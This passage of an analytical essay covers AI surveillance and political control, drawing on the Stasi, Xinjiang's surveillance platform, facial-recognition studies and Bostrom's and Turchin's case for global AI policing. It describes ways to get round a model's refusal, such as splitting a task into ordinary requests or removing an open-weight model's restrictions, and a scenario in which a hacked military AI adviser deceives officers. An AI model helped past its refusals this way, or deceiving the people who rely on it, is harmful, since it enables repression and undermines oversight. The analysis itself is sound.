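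Forethought said in April 2025 that all three risk factors required AI much more advanced than anything then available. Two of them, loyalty to one leader and hidden loyalty, would also require governments or armies to use AI widely in important roles. Narrow surveillance AI doesn't meet those conditions, because a program that recognises faces can't command a battalion or replace a judge. AI hacking has probably come closest to meeting them since then, as the Astra models' results in AISI's tests suggest, but a coup would require much more than hacking.

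Narrow AI could still produce weaker versions of these dangers. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use. Forethought expects cheap AI labour to let leaders use them more fully, for example by prosecuting opponents while ignoring the same offences by friends. A general-purpose model could read the files of political opponents as cheaply as those of suspected terrorists. A simple search tool also works for whoever operates it, so a leader needs only a handful of obedient operators.

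Hidden loyalty is older than AI. Crypto AG's cipher machines protected a government's messages from everyone except the CIA and its partners. The supplier of a surveillance system could similarly keep a copy of the data the system collected, or remove certain people from the results, without advanced AI. Exclusive access to a rival politician's messages could also be very useful even if no machine planned what to do with them.

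Small improvements in surveillance might have large political effects. *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2019) models rulers who decide whether to allow open opposition. Rulers who can repress it completely do so. Rulers with less capacity may gamble on allowing it, because their supporters have more reason to defend a regime that could lose. In the model, even a moderate change in the capacity to repress could change policy drastically. If that is right, AI that made a police force only somewhat better could lead a ruler to stop tolerating opponents.

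### How many people does a plot need?

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and some 189,000 informants in a country of roughly 16 million. Any of the employees could have leaked what they knew. AI could let a service watch as many people with a much smaller staff, which would make abuses of power easier to keep secret.

Suppose that each person in a plot has an independent 1% chance of refusing or leaking, and that one such person is enough to ruin it. A plot that needs *n* people then stays intact with probability 0.99^*n*. With 1,000 people, that probability is about 1 in 23,000. If AI could do the work of 950 of them, it would rise to about 60%.

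This result depends heavily on the assumption that people act independently. People in the same plot have often been chosen by the same leader, fear the same punishment and believe the same propaganda. Suppose that in one plot out of ten these shared influences keep everybody loyal, while in the other nine each person refuses or leaks with probability 1.1%. The average risk per person is still about 1%. But a plot of 1,000 people now has about a 10% chance of staying intact, while the chance for a plot of 50 hardly changes, at about 62%. Replacing 950 people with AI would then make the plot about six times as likely to hold together, rather than about 14,000 times as likely.

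Plots can also survive some refusals. If each of 1,000 participants independently had a 1% chance of refusing, and it took ten refusals to stop the plot, it would go ahead about 46% of the time. But one public refusal might encourage others, and a single leak to the right person could end the plot. Many participants may not even know they are in a plot. A clerk who compiles a list of addresses for a mass arrest may think it is for the census.

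A plot can stay secret until the last moment and still fail. Davidson writes that discontent after a military coup in Ghana was so widespread that the soldiers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. They needed the rest of society to keep the country running. An intelligence service with excellent surveillance would also depend on the rest of society unless AI could do much of the country's work, which would take far more than narrow AI.

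### Rival agencies

The army, the police and other services can be a serious obstacle to an intelligence service that tries to take over. After Stalin died in 1953, the other Soviet leaders feared Beria, who again controlled the security police. They arrested him with the army's help and had him shot.

Rivalry between agencies protects a country best when each has its own tools and sources. A service that could read the others' messages might see resistance forming and arrest the organisers before they could act. If every agency used the same supplier's model, one hidden loyalty or software flaw could affect them all. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses, and it tells everyone that a coup already has broad support. American agencies are separate, but most of their classified AI models run on Amazon's cloud.

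Competition between agencies can also be dangerous. In South Korea it contributed to Park's death, and the head of another agency then used the investigation to take power. Greitens's work suggests that rulers who divide their agencies to protect themselves may also get worse information and more violence.

### Records

Instructing an AI should leave more evidence than talking to someone in a corridor, because a computer can store every instruction an official gives a model, along with the time and the official's name. Forethought wants AI companies to keep such logs and review them, because a plot may look harmless in any one session.

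In Peru, a video of a bribe helped bring down a president, but it could easily have had no effect. In the 1990s Vladimiro Montesinos effectively ran the country's intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) describes how he bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television stations, and filmed many of the payments. On September 14, 2000, a small cable channel that he had not bribed broadcast a video of him giving $15,000 to a member of Congress. Two days later Fujimori announced new elections in which he would not stand, and by the end of November he was out of office.

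The video was about four months old when it aired. It brought the government down only because someone leaked it and a channel outside Montesinos's control was willing to show it. An AI log could be just as damaging, but if it stays on a service's classified computers, no one outside may ever see it. A powerful official might also cite national security to demand access without logging.

### Distrustful leaders

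Leaders know that intelligence services can be dangerous to them. Stalin had two successive heads of his security police, Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov, put to death. A leader as suspicious as Stalin would be unlikely to let one service have sole control of an unmatched surveillance system.

The head of government might move this power into his own office and put relatives in charge, rather than share it with parliament or the courts. That would weaken the intelligence service but leave everyone else as exposed as before. It could also remove some useful resistance, because career intelligence officers sometimes object to illegal orders.

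The ruler would still have to trust somebody who understood the system. Rulers often prefer loyal subordinates to competent ones, because competent ones are better able to betray them. But a loyal, unskilled official could not tell whether the AI was overlooking certain people. Perhaps only the supplier or a few engineers could check, and they would gain influence as the ruler came to depend on the system.

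### Models that refuse

An AI model might refuse to help with a coup, since companies already train their models to decline some harmful requests. AI could therefore be a better safeguard than officials, who can be intimidated by threats to their families. Forethought suggests training models to follow the law and report attempts to seize power, but admits that this training might not settle how a model should act if a president and a court disagreed about what the law was.

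An agency may be able to get round an AI model's refusal. It could ask the supplier for a less restricted version, or take an open-weight model and remove its restrictions. It could also divide the work into ordinary requests. A model that refuses to help arrest the opposition may still summarise a politician's travel records, list her relatives and translate her letters.

Refusals by models are also far less independent than refusals by people. Officials might object to an order for many different reasons, but copies of one model have the same training, so if one copy accepts the order, the others probably will too. Replacing officials with copies of a reliably law-abiding model could stop a plot that people would have gone along with. But if the model had a flaw that a plotter knew how to use, every copy might obey.

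### The service, the leader or the supplier

The balance of power among the company, the intelligence service and the head of government would depend heavily on which of them could run the system without the others. If a company runs the model on its own computers, it can cut the service off, much as Anthropic cut off all its users in June 2026 after the government restricted exports of its newest models. That episode also shows how much power the government had over the company. If the service has its own copy and enough chips, the company loses most of its power over the service until the service wants a newer model. The head of government can usually dismiss the head of the service, but may hesitate if the service has been reading his messages.

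A ruler who replaced 1,000 officials with AI and kept 50 engineers would still face the guardianship dilemma, with the engineers as his new guards. In the selectorate example, the ruler pays each of the 50 remaining supporters about twenty times what he paid each of the original 1,000. Engineers who could shut down his surveillance system, or secretly change whom it watched, could ask for at least as much. To do without them, he would need AI that could maintain and repair itself and that he could trust without any expert's help. That is well beyond the narrow AI Turchin had in mind.

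## What does the record show about AI surveillance and political control?

Surveillance might suppress protest, keep rulers in office, or give more power to the services that conduct it. One of these effects doesn't imply another, because most protests never threaten a government, and a ruler can stay in office while his security chief becomes more powerful than he is. There is decent evidence that AI surveillance suppresses protest, but much less for the other two effects.

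### The Stasi

East Germany is the best-studied case of mass surveillance before AI, because protesters occupied the Stasi's offices from December 1989 and saved many of its files. Even so, the estimate of how many informers it had in 1989 has been revised to 189,000. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported an earlier estimate of 174,000, and that about 620,000 people had worked undercover for the Stasi over its history. Most were ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

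The Stasi generally preferred quiet punishments to trials. It could keep a student out of university, block a promotion or spread a half-true story about a critic, and the critic's relatives often suffered too.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, estimated how Stasi surveillance affected people after the regime had gone. A simple comparison of counties could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented. But each Stasi district office chose its own methods, while Berlin ran nearly everything else, so two similar counties on either side of a district border could have very different numbers of informers. Lichter and colleagues compared such neighbours, and predicted each county's number of informers from the average in the rest of its district, to remove the influence of purely local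 reasons for recruiting.

The researchers then used a household survey that followed East Germans from June 1990, and matched people to the county where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell. The average county had 38 active informers per 10,000 people. An extra 14 per 10,000 reduced trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation, cut monthly income by €84, and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People from heavily watched counties also took less part in politics. According to ZEW, a German economics institute, the effects weaken from one generation to the next.

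The estimates grew larger as the comparison became stricter, which makes them more credible. But a district office that recruited informers zealously was probably zealous in other ways too, such as making arrests, so informers may not have caused all of the harm. The study did not measure protest under the regime, but it suggests why protest might have been rare, since people who distrust strangers will find it hard to organise with them.

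### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. By credible estimates, the authorities have detained as many as a million of them in camps since late 2016. Police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to help choose whom to investigate. It collects data on everyone in the region and flags people as suspicious.

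The most detailed account is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The group obtained a copy of the phone app that officers used with the platform, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineered it. Cure53 had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so its analysis shows which tasks the app assigned to officers, but not how often they carried them out or how accurate the data was.

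Officers used the app to record details as small as a person's height to the centimetre and the colour of their car, and linked these to the person's national identity number. The platform combined these records with data from other sources.

| Source | Examples of what could make someone a suspect |
|---|---|
| Phones | Using a phone registered to somebody else, or any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp |
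| Identity cards and vehicles | Leaving the area where the person is registered without police permission |
| Electricity meters | Using more power than "normal" |
| Border records | Staying abroad "too long" |
| Family ties | Having a relative with a new phone number or foreign links |
| Reports by officials | Avoiding the neighbours or the front door |

The app then sent an officer to investigate, who might question the person and search their phone. Officials also received lists of people to consider for detention and were told that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Others could live at home but could not leave their area, enter public places or go abroad.

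In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked internal bulletin showing that the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and put another 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of those flagged. A later leak listed more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, including a woman listed because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when researchers rang it.

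Sania and colleagues report that the cameras used advanced computer vision, but simple rules determined whom to detain. False positives did not stop the system, because officials treated suspicion as enough reason to detain someone. Human Rights Watch concluded that gathering information on real terrorism did not seem to be a central goal.

It also took many people to run. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that Xinjiang advertised about 90,000 security jobs in the year to July 2017. That makes it hard to know what AI contributed to the quiet that followed. Detaining up to a million people would probably have suppressed protest without software, although the platform made it easier to choose whom to detain and to watch everyone else.

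### Language models in Chinese security work

Newer evidence concerns language models, which can analyse what people write. In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese database of 133,000 examples meant to help a language model find politically sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. Nobody has established who built the system. Older censorship software mostly looks for banned words, whereas a language model can detect criticism that avoids them.

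The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in December 2025 that Chinese institutions were developing models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, partly to monitor opinion. Few police officers can read those languages, so the models could remove a practical limit on surveillance.

OpenAI has published several cases involving its users. In February 2025 it said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to work on a tool for searching foreign social media for calls to protest. The users claimed that Chinese security services received the results, but OpenAI could not confirm this. In October it described a user, apparently linked to a government body, who wanted help planning a system to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records.

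In another case, from February 2026, someone who appeared to work in Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on the harassment of critics abroad. In one incident, operatives had posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident. ChatGPT refused to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later reports suggested the campaign had gone ahead anyway.

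These cases are better evidence of what officials want than of what works. They also come from people careless enough to discuss secret work with an American company. A better-run unit would use a Chinese model on its own computers, and outsiders would not find out.

### Does facial recognition reduce unrest?

The best statistical evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combines news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. About 28,000 of the contracts were between public security bodies and companies that make facial recognition AI. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

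Local police bought more facial recognition after unrest, mostly in the following three months, and also bought more high-resolution cameras. Agencies that acquired more AI later hired fewer police and moved towards skilled desk jobs, which fits the argument that AI lets a government watch people with a smaller staff. But a government may want both AI and a large staff, as Xinjiang's hiring drive suggests.

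It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy AI where they expect trouble. The places with the most AI might therefore have the most protests even if the AI helps prevent them. Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people gather outdoors but is outside police control. In weather that usually leads to unrest, unrest rose less in prefectures with more police AI. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no such difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect some prefectures being richer or more modern.

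The study also tracked the companies that supplied the AI. Within two years of a first police contract from a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly 49%. Many of these products were for commercial customers. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues therefore describe a loop in which unrest leads police to buy AI, and the contracts help companies develop better AI for controlling unrest.

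The causal evidence is good but not conclusive. Although the weather is random, police did not buy AI at random, and they bought cameras and changed their staffing at the same time. The estimate may therefore capture a general improvement in policing. The data also comes from news reports, and police who can identify protesters may be able to frighten witnesses into silence. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, and that their counts closely match those of other sources.

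The study also uses "unrest" broadly. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as a threatened boycott. The study does not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability, and it can't show that any of these events would have endangered the government.

### Repression in place of public services

A ruler who can't tell opponents from everyone else may try to keep the whole population content, for example by paying for clinics and roads. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), by the political scientist Xu Xu, argues that digital surveillance lets the ruler identify the opponents and arrest them instead of spending that money.

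Xu studied the effects of the Golden Shield, a project that began around 2000 to connect police databases across China. Counties got the new systems at different times, so he could compare changes in counties that had them with changes in counties that did not yet. Surveillance was followed by higher spending on public security, more arrests of political activists and fewer public goods.

The arrests and the cuts support his theory better than the security spending does, since surveillance systems themselves cost money. His method also works only if the counties would otherwise have changed in similar ways. If officials gave the systems first to places where they already planned a crackdown, the results would exaggerate the effect. Much of the Golden Shield was older than modern facial recognition, so the study is more about digital records than AI. Still, it suggests that people who never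 protest may lose a clinic because the government no longer needs to please them, a harm that counts of protests would miss.

### Cameras and algorithms outside China

Moscow's metro introduced a facial recognition system called Sfera as a convenient way to pay fares. Sania and colleagues cite reports that by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. The police arrested many past protesters before public holidays, when no protest had begun.

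London's police use similar technology with different results. The Metropolitan Police's own figures show that its cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced 2,077 alerts, of which ten were wrong. Police made 962 arrests. The error rate is low partly because the system only compares faces with a list of wanted people, rather than predicting who is dangerous. If a government put protesters on the list, the system would identify them just as accurately. Sania and colleagues are more worried about the rules than the cameras, because British officers have wide discretion and procedures vary between deployments.

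Flock Safety, an American company, sells cameras that read number plates. Police, businesses and residents' associations use them in more than 6,000 cities, and police in one state can often search cameras in another. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of more than 12 million searches made between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that over 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. These were a tiny share of the total, but officers often gave vague reasons for their searches, so there may have been more.

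A democracy can also use AI much more violently outside its borders. Israel's Unit 8200 developed Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected militants in Gaza as possible targets for air strikes. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people and was wrong about 10% of the time. The magazine's sources said analysts sometimes took 20 seconds to approve a target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military says analysts verify that each target meets its rules and international law.

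Amsterdam abandoned SlimmeCheck, a system it had built to find welfare applications that needed investigation, after tests showed that it wrongly flagged foreigners more often and did worse than the existing method. It is the only one of the six systems Sania and colleagues studied that officials have formally dismantled. Publishing its results probably made it easier for the city to stop.

Sania and colleagues found features that help authoritarian rule in democracies as well as dictatorships. But they looked for these features in six controversial systems they had chosen, and left features that might prevent abuse for later work. Their cases therefore show how abuse can happen in a democracy, but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

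### Can AI mislead a dictator?

More surveillance does not always leave a ruler better informed. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in the 2022 Foreign Affairs essay *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could make a dictator's mistakes worse. A democratic government learns from elections and a free press that a policy has failed. A dictator who has silenced his critics may train AI on data that already reflects his assumptions, take its output as independent confirmation, and act on it.

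Xinjiang's surveillance platform could easily repeat past police decisions, much as crime prediction software can send police back to the streets they already search. If officers sent a man to a camp for using too much electricity, a program trained on his file would learn to treat heavy electricity use as a sign of extremism.

There is good evidence that Chinese officials distort data. Wallace found in earlier work that provinces reported faster economic growth than their electricity use suggested in years when their leaders were changing jobs. Such distortion can also cause an automated system to fail. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a network for hospitals to report unusual infections straight to Beijing. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local officials who wanted to avoid bad news kept hospitals from using the network properly, according to the New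 York Times.

The essay's mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured how often AI misleads rulers in practice. An AI that gives a ruler a false picture of the country may still find a particular protester on a train, because facial recognition doesn't depend on honest reports from officials. So AI could help a dictator arrest people while making it harder to understand why they are angry.

### Does surveillance keep rulers in office?

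In a 2020 essay, Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright reported that 37 of the 91 dictatorships they studied collapsed between 2000 and 2017. Those that survived had used significantly more digital repression on average, including censorship and internet shutdowns as well as surveillance. This is the most direct evidence that such methods protect rulers, but it is only a correlation. A rich, well-organised regime is more likely to survive and can also afford better technology.

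East Germany's history suggests that outside military support can matter more to a regime's survival than the size of its secret police. In June 1953 strikes and demonstrations spread across the country. *A Glimpse of Freedom* (2021), a study of that uprising, says they would arguably have brought down the regime if Soviet troops had not intervened. The Stasi then grew every year for decades, according to BStU, the archive that keeps its files. By 1989 it was far larger than in 1953, but this time the Soviet troops stayed in their barracks and the regime fell.

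The Stasi also knew the organized opposition very well. In June 1989 it counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 members. On October 9 about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, nearly thirty times as many. Most of the marchers had not been activists, so no list of activists would have included them. They had kept their doubts to themselves until they saw that others shared them, and a service that looks for open dissent may miss such private doubts until it is too late.

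Other strong secret police forces have also failed to protect their rulers. In August 1978 the CIA, which worked with the Shah of Iran's feared security service, concluded that the country was not even in a "prerevolutionary" situation. The Shah fled five months later. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad's overlapping security agencies had terrorised the public for decades, but his army collapsed within two weeks when rebels attacked in late 2024. These cases show only that surveillance isn't enough on its own, since many rulers with strong secret police, including those of North Korea and Cuba, have stayed in power.

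None of these regimes had modern AI, but China did in November 2022, when a fire killed ten people in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital. Many blamed Covid restrictions for trapping the victims. Surveillance did not prevent the protests that followed in Urumqi, one of the most closely watched cities in the world, and then in Shanghai, Beijing and elsewhere. The police used phone data and cameras to find many of the protesters, and the protests soon stopped. But the government also dropped most of the restrictions within two weeks, so surveillance may not have been the main reason the protests ended.

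### Did the services gain power?

The Stasi had unusual freedom. Lichter and colleagues cite accounts that the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, exercised no control over it from the mid-1950s. Yet the Stasi called itself the party's "shield and sword" and did not try to replace the party when the regime began to fail. Erich Mielke, who had run the Stasi since 1957, lost his post two days before the Wall opened, and protesters were entering Stasi offices within weeks.

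In Xinjiang, surveillance technology seems to have given more power to senior party officials than to the police officers who used it. Human Rights Watch found that a surveillance app scored the officials using it on how well they carried out their tasks and let their superiors check on them. An officer who ignored an order to investigate a neighbour would have found that harder to hide.

China's leaders have also shown that they can remove a powerful security chief. Until 2012 Zhou Yongkang oversaw the police, the courts and much of domestic intelligence from a seat on the Politburo Standing Committee, the country's highest ruling body. When he retired, his successor did not get a seat on the committee. In 2015 a court sentenced Zhou to life in prison for bribery, abuse of power and leaking state secrets.

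## Could global surveillance be justified as protection against catastrophe?

The Chinese government watches Xinjiang to protect its own rule. A few philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether surveillance on a much larger scale could be used to stop anyone from destroying civilisation, a purpose most people would support. Turchin cared about a decisive lead for the same reason, because he thought it might be the only chance to prevent a hostile superintelligence.

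### From the AI Nanny to the AI police

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wondered whether an "AI Nanny" might be the best path for humanity. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describes a machine with mildly superhuman intelligence and the power to watch people. The machine would prevent the Singularity, the point at which AI quickly advances beyond human understanding, or delay it until people knew how to bring it about safely.

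A summary on the Alignment Forum says a Nanny AI would be connected to a worldwide surveillance network and control humanity's robots. GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* adds that it would block any technology that could hinder it, reinterpret its goals when people asked it to, and hand control to another AI at a set time.

According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of building a safe superintelligence. Goertzel's own list of requirements suggests why, since the Nanny would have to block any AI that threatened it but make way for its successor, and let people correct its goals without letting a dictator rewrite them. Programmers who could reliably build such a machine would have less need to delay superintelligence. Goertzel admitted that the Nanny was risky but thought the alternative was worse.

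Turchin's answer was to build the Nanny from narrow AI, though general-purpose models have weakened his hope that it would be easier to control. His plan has four steps:

1. A state gains a decisive lead and knows that it has one.
2. It uses the lead to take control of the world.
3. It builds a global "AI police" to watch every possible source of catastrophe, including nuclear weapons, biology and unauthorised AI research.
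4. It bans advanced AI research, or lets it advance slowly along a safe path.

The AI police would do what intelligence services do now, but with complete coverage. They would identify every research centre able to build dangerous AI and install monitoring software there. Turchin worried that such a centralised system might fail to monitor its own operators.

He says he does not recommend the plan and presents it only as the logical course for a hypothetical "rational" agent. He calls it dangerous and possibly immoral, because it means starting a war against the whole world without an overwhelming advantage. He would much prefer countries to set up a United Nations committee to prevent global catastrophes. He thinks this is unlikely unless an obvious danger, such as an approaching asteroid, brings them together. He thinks even the committee would need AI police.

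After a successful takeover, the new rulers might fail to foresee the next danger if they avoided advanced AI, and would have to learn to control it if they used it. Turchin also expected that anyone who took over the world would probably do so for nationalist or sectarian reasons and might care little about AI safety.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom made the best-known argument for global policing in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a year after Turchin's. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it.

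His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls inventions of this kind "recipes for ruin". Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but physicists did not know this before they investigated.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this term for a world in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people have widely varying motives. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall in global output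 of more than half for over a decade.

Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability.

| His example | What goes wrong | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Preventive policing in every country |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Global governance |
| Worse global warming | Huge numbers of people profit from small harms that add up | Global governance that makes every state do its part |
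| Surprising strangelets | An experiment that everyone thought safe destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone else is cautious too |

To show what preventive policing might require, he imagines a "high-tech panopticon" whose parts have deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", which hangs around the neck and has cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and may question the wearer or send a drone or the police.

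Bostrom says that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the world for less than 1% of global output. Covering the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost roughly $1.1 trillion a year. That was less than 1% of global output after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries, but about 1.2% at market exchange rates. The $140 is an assumption about how far prices might fall, not an estimate of the current cost.

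The number of officers needed depends on how often the AI raises an alarm. If it sent each of 8 billion people's feeds to an officer for five minutes once a year, the work would take about 370,000 full-time officers. If it did so once a week, the work would take about 19 million.

Bostrom offers one reason in favour of surveillance and world government, but leaves the overall judgement to others. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the dangers of these powers, and warns readers not to take this as a sign that the dangers are small.

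To get from there to Turchin's plan, someone would have to defend four claims:

1. Some technology will let small groups destroy civilisation.
2. Only near-total surveillance would stop them.
3. One state must run it.
4. The system would stay aimed at that purpose.

### Could a small group destroy civilisation?

The argument for global surveillance requires both a sufficiently destructive technology and people willing to use it. Bostrom calls those people the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they plausibly number more than one in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* replies that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That may be true, but it is consistent with Bostrom's estimate, and a single person with a deadly enough virus could cause a catastrophe.

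Some groups clearly want to kill on a huge scale, but so far the means have been hard to get. Bostrom points out that al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. Aum had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its best-known attack, with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed just over a dozen people.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see data showing such a trend, whether with guns, germs, planes or hacking. He also warns that "bad cases make bad law", so planning around unlikely extremes may lead to poor policy.

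The lack of a trend doesn't refute Bostrom, because a catastrophic technology could be discovered suddenly. But his hypothesis is hard to test, since a long run of safe inventions is compatible with its being true or false. It is plausible enough to justify precautions in biology, where one release of a germ might spread around the world, but it is a much weaker reason to put cameras on everyone now.

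### Would anything less than total surveillance work?

Bostrom's answer depends on how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology. Nobody knows the number. One person might be enough, or it might take thousands, each destroying a city. He suggests treating each tenfold range, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100, as about equally likely.

Suppose, for illustration, that the number needed lies somewhere between one and 10,000, and that 10,000 people are willing to attack.

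| Share of attackers stopped | Attackers left | Chance of devastation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 92% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 75% |
| 99% | 100 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 25% |

Bostrom uses this reasoning to show that making people less violent would not help much, since halving the number of attackers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. The same reasoning applies equally to surveillance. In this example, a system that stopped 99% of attackers would still leave half the risk, so the panopticon would have to be almost perfect to provide the protection he wants. Careful plotters would also be the most likely to find its gaps.

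Other measures could target a particular danger. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine for it. Governments could check the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories, improve the monitoring of outbreaks and fund better air filters. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* considers vaccines as another alternative to surveillance. These measures also work against accidents and natural epidemics.

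Bostrom agrees that starting with such measures may be wise, but says they would cover only some possible threats. A laboratory might publish a result, and the following week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions. A global surveillance system would take many years to build, so it would have to be ready before that happened. He considers building it early and leaving most of it switched off, which he admits would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism".

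But an AI surveillance system can't detect a threat that nobody has described. If the dangerous recipe used ordinary kitchen equipment, the system would classify making it as cooking until officials learned of the recipe and set the system to detect it. Having the system already in place would then let them respond everywhere within hours, which could be extremely valuable, but it would not protect anyone from the first person to discover the recipe.

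Governments might also use cruder methods. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. That is about the ratio in the earlier example of a search for plotters. Imprisoning that many innocent people would itself do serious harm, and it might turn some of them into attackers.

### Does one state have to run it?

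If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country without good controls would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. This is a good argument for extending surveillance to every country, but not for putting one country in charge. He says his hypothesis is compatible with either a dominant superpower imposing the system in an emergency or strong international institutions running it.

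A superpower might act faster than states trying to negotiate an agreement. Bostrom notes that the nuclear powers spent well over $10 trillion on their arsenals during the Cold War and, despite decades of talks, achieved only limited disarmament. Cooperation can work, as it did when countries agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but replacing a refrigerant is a much smaller sacrifice than letting foreigners monitor a country's laboratories.

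The superpower's speed is of little use if it has to win a war first. Rivals with nuclear weapons could retaliate, and they might attack before the lead was complete. Turchin hoped that an enemy that saw it could not win would surrender and accept inspections. He conceded that the superpower might have to show convincingly that it could disarm the enemy, and that a smaller advantage would make the process riskier and more violent.

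Turchin's plan also creates one of the dangers it is meant to remove. In his "safe first strike" example, Bostrom imagines a technology that makes missile submarines easy to track, so that whichever side strikes first survives. Turchin's leading state would be trying to acquire this kind of ability. If it succeeded, it would have drawn a black ball itself, and everyone else would have to hope that the state never used the ability.

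A decisive lead may also end before the leader can build a global surveillance system. Turchin expected such a lead to last no more than a year, while Bostrom expects a panopticon to take many years to build. The leader would have to use its brief advantage to stop its rivals from catching up, then hold them back until the system was finished. Some ways of gaining a lead also wouldn't help with policing. Turchin notes that a program that could win a nuclear war could not search laboratories, so the winner would need to invent something else quickly.

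### Would the system keep to its purpose?

Bostrom's argument supports a narrow power to stop acts that an overwhelming majority of people condemn, but the equipment could be used for much more. A surveillance tag that can detect someone making a virus can also detect someone planning a strike or reading a banned book, and officials could change the list of forbidden acts without replacing the cameras.

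*Stable totalitarianism* similarly warns that totalitarian leaders could capture international bodies set up to prevent the misuse of technology. Turchin also worried about ordinary corruption. In a "mafia state", officials care mostly about staying in power and making money, and they might rent out the AI police to their friends. They would also be poor guardians against distant catastrophes, which wouldn't affect this year's profits.

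Bostrom replies that countries may build powerful surveillance anyway, and that a system built carefully in calm times could prevent a worse one built in panic after an attack. He adds that even if surveillance did make tyranny more likely, the protection might be worth that risk.

Whether global surveillance could be justified depends on how bad the tyranny it might enable would be. Suppose surveillance cut the chance of a devastating attack from 10% to 2% but raised the chance of permanent tyranny from 1% to 5%. It would be worthwhile only if permanent tyranny were less than twice as bad as the attack. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones. But people could recover within a few generations from some of the disasters that Bostrom counts as devastation, while permanent tyranny by definition rules out recovery.

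### Could tyranny become permanent?

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, argued that a world government could make totalitarian rule last. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, but their successors were less extreme. He reasoned that a regime that wanted to last would therefore have to find successors as committed as its founder.

Foreign countries make this harder. In a draft that Econlib (2005) quotes, Caplan says that a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals. The Soviet Union, for example, sent Alexander Yakovlev to study at Columbia University in New York in 1958, and he later spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. In the 1980s he helped Mikhail Gorbachev relax censorship.

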